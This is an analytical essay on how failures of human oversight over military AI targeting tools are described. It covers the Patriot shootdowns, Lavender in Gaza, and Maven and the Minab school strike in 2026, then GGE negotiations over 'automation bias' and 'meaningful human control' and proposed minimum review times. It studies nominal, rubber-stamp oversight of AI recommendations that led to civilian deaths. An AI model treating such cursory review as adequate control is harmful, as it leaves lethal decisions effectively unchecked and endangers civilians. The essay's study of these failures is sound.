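The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks. The war was very different, with nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 allied flights in the first month. On these figures, two of the 11 targets the Patriots engaged, or 18%, were friendly aircraft, even though they shot down only about one in every 20,500 allied flights. A crew may trust a system because it almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, without realising how often its alarms are wrong.

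John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report on its automation for the think tank CNAS. He argues that the army automated much of the job and then trained operators mainly in routine drills, and that they trusted the system without the expertise to recognise when it was wrong. On this view, an extra minute would do little to help an operator who does not know what to look for.

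In their 2024 work on AI safety, Kahn and colleagues also treat the Patriot as a case of automation bias, but they trace the bias to organisational policies and procedures, and compare the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis. *Machine Failing* again points to software development. An army could act on all these explanations by retraining operators, changing its procedures and involving crews earlier in writing the software. The most popular labels for the Patriot and the Vincennes are harder to act on together, because air defence crews would have to trust the computer less to correct automation bias and more to correct algorithm aversion.

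### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a program, Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One anonymous source said that human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The magazines also reported that the program made what the military regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

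The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

In both accounts, software combines intelligence about people and a person decides what happens next. The accounts conflict over whether the output worked as a target list and how carefully anyone checked it. The independent examination required by the rule could still have taken 20 seconds or less, and other reviewers may not have followed the one source's routine. Records of how long reviewers spent on each person and which files they opened could settle much of this, but the military has not published any.

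The often-quoted rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day comes from an earlier report on the Habsora program, so combining it with the 20-second review time would not show how busy Lavender's reviewers were.

If the 20-second account is accurate, the reviewer did check each target, but only to confirm that the target was male. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. The check would remove the ten women and leave 90 wrongly marked men among 990 people, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 9%. To find a man whom the program had confused with somebody else, the reviewer would have to look at other evidence, such as who was using his phone.

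Amoroso and colleagues apply the terms rubber-stamping, automation bias and "authority bias" to these reports. Authority bias is the tendency to give more weight to an authority figure's opinion. They also conclude that the reported practice breaches the rule on precautions. In their view, a military that knows about the 10% error rate accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it may not lawfully attack.

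The legal argument depends on the press reports being accurate, but it also shows why automation bias may be the wrong explanation. If commanders knew the error rate and told reviewers to check only the target's sex, the reviewers were following orders, and the remedy would be to change the orders. Training and supervision would make more sense if commanders had ordered a full review and the reviewers skipped it.

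### The air campaign against Iran, 2026

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House later put the figure at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

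Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map. It uses AI to label possible targets and can suggest which unit should strike and with which weapon. Cooper said that AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but did not name the systems.

None of these figures shows how long anyone spent checking a target. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives about 86 seconds per target, but many people worked in parallel, and they prepared at least some of the targets before the war began. Without records of individual reviews, the pace of the strikes is weak evidence of how carefully people checked each target.

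CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, because people still validate the AI's labels. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This supports the claim that software can free up time for analysis. But CSIS does not give error rates for either team, and a team of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

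Outside observers have described the same campaign in conflicting terms. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts think human oversight is shrinking to a rubber stamp. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) discusses automation bias and quotes Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, who said commanders faced greater pressure to create targets quickly. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls the claim that humans have left the loop a persistent misunderstanding. At a Pentagon briefing in April, Cooper said that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

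Cooper's statement and the criticism could both be true, since a person who approves a strike without scrutinizing it is still in the loop. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it was unclear in March exactly how the forces were using Maven. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise role of such software in a particular use of force.

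### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials who spoke anonymously.

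The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets.

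The officials said an order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes in Maven. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

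The Pentagon had also cut most of its teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and had reduced the team at the command running the campaign from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the school before the strike. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have revealed the mistake.

According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, which amounted to recklessness and a war crime. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior commander was at the site. Verifying that intelligence would have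 been different from checking the database entry, because staff would have had to establish where a particular person was on a particular day. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The deaths and the visible changes to the site are well documented. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although its preliminary inquiry reportedly found that its forces were probably to blame. Maven's part in the strike is much less certain. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack the school.

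### One strike, six labels

The Minab strike is the clearest example of one event with many labels. The remedies in this table are inferred from each label, and the people who used it may not have proposed them.

| Label | Who applied it | What it suggests went wrong | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Officials quoted in the New York Times, according to Klare | Staff did not update the intelligence | Update and connect the databases |
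| Over-reliance on AI | Officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times | Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Teach staff what Maven checks |
| Automation bias | Observers whom Klare describes | People relied on what the machine told them | Require an independent look at the evidence |
| Danger of semi-autonomous warfare | A Ukrainian drone developer | The way people and machines share the work | Unclear |
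| Failure to take feasible precautions | Human Rights Watch | The force did not verify the target | Reform and accountability |
| Recklessness | The UN mission | The force went ahead despite a known risk | Prosecution |

Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported the drone developer's comment. Human Rights Watch reached its legal conclusion in *Iran* (2026), within two weeks of the strike. The developer's phrase is correct in one sense, because a missile that flies to a target people have selected is a semi-autonomous weapon. But it explains little about the cause, since the missiles seem to have hit the building people chose.

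Whether the term "automation bias" fits depends on what the staff could see. If someone had a recent image of the football pitch on screen and approved the strike because Maven recommended it, that would be a commission error. If nobody looked at recent images because Maven had not raised a warning, it would be an omission error. If the staff had only the old database entry, the term would not apply, because they were relying on bad information. The officials' account fits an omission error best, but the Pentagon has not said which images the staff had or opened.

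It is also not certain that speed caused the Minab strike. The database had been wrong for about nine years, and a slow process can also repeat an old mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff chose the wrong building and their databases did not reveal the mistake. Haste at Minab may still have removed the last chances to notice the football pitch, but only if staff would have used extra time to look at a recent image.

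The label also affects how the software is changed. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature makes sense if the problem was a missing warning, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies already. But it gives staff a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, so it could make automation bias worse unless people keep checking the evidence themselves.

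Investigators could be much more certain about the Vincennes because they could compare the ship's recordings with its crew's reports. For Minab, the equivalent would be a log of what Maven displayed, what staff opened and when they approved the target. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

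## Are policy and scholarship converging on the same terms?

Some variety in the labels for the Minab strike is useful, since a lawyer and a software engineer look for different faults. But they need some shared terms if one is to fix what the other finds. "Automation bias" is becoming one. Other terms for speed-related failures are much less established, at least in the texts that governments write together.

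An older CCW rule shows what a settled term looks like. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Doctors, soldiers and lawyers all use the word "blindness", and the protocol ties it to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, which an optician can measure with a chart. The term passes four tests:

1. Different communities use the same word.
2. They use it for the same thing.
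3. It appears in authoritative texts.
4. There is an agreed way to tell when it applies.

The table applies these tests to five terms. Its official sources are the GGE's December 2025 draft, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy and the Political Declaration on military AI. It also draws on statements to the GGE, policy articles and scholarly reviews. A handful of prominent documents can show patterns, such as diplomats adopting a term from psychology, but not how often people use each term.

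| Term | Same word? | Same thing? | In the official texts? | Agreed way to tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Yes | Roughly | Yes, but undefined | Only in experiments, which count it differently |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | Mainly among psychologists | No | No | Only in experiments |
| Rubber-stamping or nominal control | Yes, with many variants | Roughly | No | No |
| Moral buffer or detachment | No | No | No | No |
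| Flash war | Mainly among military analysts | Yes | No | No |

### The term that crossed over

Automation bias is the closest to a shared term, because both psychologists and diplomats use it. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls for states to mitigate it, and the Political Declaration calls for them to train people partly for that purpose, but neither text defines it. According to United Nations transcripts of the GGE's final week, Ukraine and Mozambique supported the clause on automation bias, and Peru counted it among the draft's major achievements. Türkiye had no difficulty with the clause, and none of the four delegations asked what the term meant.

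States disagreed about what kind of problem bias is. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, the United States called it "fundamentally a challenge for personnel" and wanted to move it to the measures on responsibility and accountability. The United Kingdom thought this helpful. Ukraine considered reducing bias part of the legal duty to take precautions in attack, so it wanted states to be told that they "must" do it, not that they "should".

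These views imply different remedies. If automation bias is a challenge for personnel, an army might train its operators to resist it. If reducing it is a legal precaution, a commander planning an attack must ensure that somebody can check the machine's output, and may break the law by failing to.

The American proposal was also narrower than the draft, because it would have covered only automation bias that may increase the risk of harm to civilians and civilian objects. It might not have covered one of the standard examples of automation bias. In 2003 a Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification and shot down a British Tornado, killing allied aircrew rather than civilians.

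Scholars and advocates also disagree about whether the term covers every kind of over-reliance. ARI includes speed in its description, writing that the tendency "intensifies as decision timelines compress", but experiments on this have had mixed results.

The fourth test is the hardest for automation bias to pass, because researchers count it in different ways, and none of these counts can be made in a real operation unless someone knows which recommendations were wrong.

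An army could get round this by mixing known mistakes into a training exercise and recording how many its analysts catch. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The army would also need to know how many mistakes the same analysts catch without the software, because otherwise it might confuse the effects of poor eyesight or bad images with automation bias.

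### Why the others stayed behind

Psychologists can measure the out-of-the-loop problem, but its name is an obstacle to shared terminology. A diplomat may take "out of the loop" to mean that no operator is present, while a psychologist may take it to mean that the operator is present but disengaged.

Rubber-stamping has the opposite problem, because the expression is widely understood but nobody has defined where it begins. Writers also keep adding variants. ARI describes one operator who is in the loop "in name only" and another who is only a "witness". In *Preventing Blind Trust*, an article on American and Chinese military AI, Jeong and Yeo write of a "passive validator". These phrases mean much the same thing, but they don't distinguish an operator who is careless from one whose job leaves no room for care. A time threshold would not settle where rubber-stamping begins, since a quick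 approval can also be a sensible final check.

"Moral buffer" is still used mostly by interface designers and ethicists, and "detachment" can mean distance, numbness or a weaker sense of responsibility. Neither term appears in the GGE's December draft. The closest wording was a request for "due regard for ethical considerations", and the adopted report dropped the reference to ethics.

"Flash war" has a fairly stable meaning, but the GGE is an awkward place to use it because the group's text is about how a state uses its own weapons lawfully. In a flash war, two states might each follow their own rules and still escalate by accident. Rivals are more likely to need the term in crisis negotiations, for example over whether their fleets should switch off automatic fire when they meet.

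Governments may also have found automation bias easier to accept because it seems to place the fault in the operator's thinking. Training an operator demands less of a government than hiring more reviewers or accepting fewer strikes, the obvious remedies for nominal control. A simpler explanation is that automation bias had been studied in experiments for decades, and both probably played a part.

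### Agreement on "control" is thinner than it looks

*Because we take our values to war*, a study in the Chicago Journal of International Law, coded states' submissions on autonomous weapons up to mid-2024 and found that 89% of them emphasised meaningful human control. This shows broad support for the idea, but it does not show that states define it the same way.

*Command Responsibility* (2021) describes how widely definitions of meaningful human control could differ. The United States and others may read the phrase as a requirement to carry out the commander's intent and keep human judgment over the use of force. States more hesitant about autonomous weapons may read it as direct human control of everything the weapon does. The article proposes a definition in between, the control necessary for responsible command. That would help with a drone that flies beyond radio range, because it concerns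 what the commander decided beforehand. It would help less with speed, because a commander may be fully responsible for a unit whose reviewers still have only 20 seconds for each target.

*Human control, bias and risk* (2025), by the think tank InterAgency Institute, draws on transcripts of the GGE's 2024 sessions and identifies deadlocks over how to put all three ideas in its title into practice. The results are preliminary, and Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, paid for the work. But the debates of September 2026 support the finding on human control, since delegations were still arguing about it on the last day. Delegations seem to have made more progress on bias. By then they were arguing mainly about the scope and position of the two clauses, and few questioned whether to have them.

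American and Chinese experts have been working on a shared glossary of AI terms in an unofficial "Track II" dialogue, where participants do not negotiate for their governments. As of October 2025 they had not finished it, according to Jeong and Yeo. The Chinese side had begun to explain what it understood by "meaningful human control", but the American list did not include the term. This fits the US government's preference for "judgment" in the official talks.

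Jeong and Yeo suggest that the two governments start from their shared worry about automation bias and work towards a common understanding of control. That order is sensible because each side can admit that its officers might trust a machine too much without giving up a negotiating position. But their own article shows how easily the terms are confused. It says that within the CCW, "meaningful" has been interpreted as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second term is the Pentagon's, and the GGE's December draft contains neither.

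Governments also discuss weapons separately from other military software. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions. The separation is especially awkward for automation bias because many of the reported cases involve software that the GGE's text does not cover.

### Does it matter which words they use?

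People who want precise terms worry that a state can accept a loose one and change nothing. In its *General statement* (2024) to the GGE, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, asked for specifications so that states would not fall back on "nominal human control". After the GGE adopted its report, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to a United Nations transcript. ARI similarly complains that the Pentagon's directive does not specify what counts as judgment, so an operator could satisfy it by authorising a recommendation after a quick scan.

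Suppose two armies promise to mitigate automation bias. One gives its analysts an hour's lecture each year, while the other makes them record their own assessment of a target before they see the software's output. Both can report that they have kept the promise, so a diplomat comparing the reports would learn little about what either army does.

Campaigners argued over single words for this reason. In the GGE's final week, Human Rights Watch strongly recommended attaching "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026), but the GGE did not adopt the recommendation. That week's programme, published by UNODA, listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

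The argument for flexible wording is that states might not agree on any text without it. Greece preferred the older phrase on human control but accepted the new one. Denmark could support the September draft partly because it was not a binding treaty and states could adjust the finer points later. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" but thought parts of it gave useful direction. The Review Conference in November then got its mandate by replacing "negotiate" with "develop". Flexible wording also leaves room for military doctrine, which can set different procedures for a ship and a targeting office. Officers can revise doctrine much faster than diplomats can amend a treaty.

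Asking for a definition can also be a way to get a term dropped. In September, Russia objected that it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and it offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates pointed out that none had been agreed. The chair had just linked "traceable" to individual accountability, but the British delegate said the word usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, not to finding the person responsible. Pakistan, by contrast, distinguished the terms by purpose. It said that predictability lets people anticipate what a weapon will do, reliability means the weapon does so consistently, and investigators need traceability and explainability afterwards.

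By 3 September the chair had dropped explainability, which Chile complained about, and the adopted report contains none of these terms. Automation bias was still in the draft on 3 September, although the GGE's drafts had defined it no better than the others. The other terms were dropped partly because they were vague and partly because the United States had legal objections to them. But if a delegation had demanded a definition of automation bias that week, that term might well have been dropped too.

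A broad phrase such as "control and human judgment" does little harm if the measures under it are specific, because an inspector could check a timer or a limit on targets without settling what control means. It does more harm when a state can choose which measures to follow, as some governments say they can. A rule can also address a failure without naming it. The ICRC (2026) summarised its proposals for a treaty without using any of the five terms in the table. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for targets to be restricted to objects that are military by nature. Either rule would limit the damage from a hurried decision.

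Precise terms are most useful when people have to choose a remedy. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about military AI go wrong because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another, so people should name the system they mean. Naming the specific failure would help too. Automation bias, for example, is a common objection to software that recommends targets, but it explains little about a drone that nobody can contact after launch. The danger there is that the commander's decision has gone out of date.

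The four workshops that the UN institute UNIDIR ran during the September session may be the start of a practical solution. Delegates worked through realistic scenarios and legal questions about them. If UNIDIR also asked delegates to name what had gone wrong in each scenario and compared their answers, it would find out fairly quickly whether, for example, a Norwegian and a Pakistani delegate mean the same thing by "automation bias".

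### Putting a number on time

Another way to avoid vague terms is to specify a length of time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that time should be a parameter of human control. It proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack, which commanders could extend.

The driving studies behind ARI's figure give a lower limit of about three seconds. Drivers' understanding keeps improving after that, but more slowly beyond about seven seconds. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made soldiers noticeably worse at telling friend from foe.

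The evidence for the lower limit is reasonable for a task as simple as looking at a road. But people were still gaining understanding at five seconds, so stopping there gives up some understanding for speed. The upper limit is based on a different kind of delay, in which soldiers see the wrong positions because their screens are ten seconds out of date. An officer who thinks for ten seconds in front of a live screen doesn't have that problem.

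Experiments on automated advice also suggest that five seconds is too short for many decisions, since people followed wrong advice even when they had ten or twelve seconds to respond.

A number would still have advantages. It passes the fourth test easily, because a computer can record when a recommendation appeared and when the weapon fired. It would stop a contractor from building a system that attacks the instant somebody touches the screen. It would also be harder to reinterpret than "appropriate", just as 20/200 is harder to reinterpret than "blind".

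It is hard to decide where ARI's five-second default should apply. It covers decisions that are not time-critical, but five seconds is far too little for those. A decision to strike a house that will still be there tomorrow deserves an hour, for example. Decisions about incoming missiles are exempt. The rule would make the most difference in cases between these two, such as when an officer has to decide whether a fast boat is about to attack, but those are also the cases where a commander is most likely to ask for a waiver.

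The exemption is also weak because software often decides what counts as an incoming munition. ARI uses the Tornado shootdown to illustrate the danger of giving people too little time, but the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for its radar. If the exemption depended on the system's classification, the five-second minimum would not have protected the Tornado's crew. ARI also puts the time available at under ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the Patriot's crew already had far more than the minimum. ARI acknowledges that the case does not prove five seconds would have prevented the deaths.

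ARI also accepts that the delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems without one, but argues that American systems already operate with delays, such as slow data links. This only partly answers the objection, because the five seconds would often add to those delays.

A minimum time guarantees a pause, but not that anyone will use it to assess the target. If the minimum is five seconds, an analyst might spend them staring at the confidence score, or learn to click on the sixth. A drone with no radio link could also wait five seconds without anyone watching. Noel Sharkey's guidelines for human control are more demanding. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top target on a ranked list unless they have enough time and attention for deliberate reasoning. If twelve recommendations appear at once, their waiting periods run simultaneously, so after five seconds an officer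 could approve them all with an average of less than half a second's thought for each.

A rule could require reviewers to complete a step instead of waiting for a set time. For example, they might have to open an image less than a week old before they could approve a strike on a building. At Minab, where the database entry was about nine years out of date, a recent image might have shown a reviewer the football pitch, which five seconds with the old entry would not have revealed. People can also click through compulsory steps without paying attention, but investigators could at least see afterwards whether a reviewer had opened the image.

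An army could also set minimum review times by planting errors in exercises and measuring how long competent reviewers need to catch most of them. It could then forbid faster approvals in that job unless the enemy's actions had set the deadline. The minimum might be eight seconds for checking a radar track and 40 minutes for checking a house. A treaty could require each army to measure these times and give its reviewers at least that long, even though no treaty could list all the figures and most armies would keep theirs secret.
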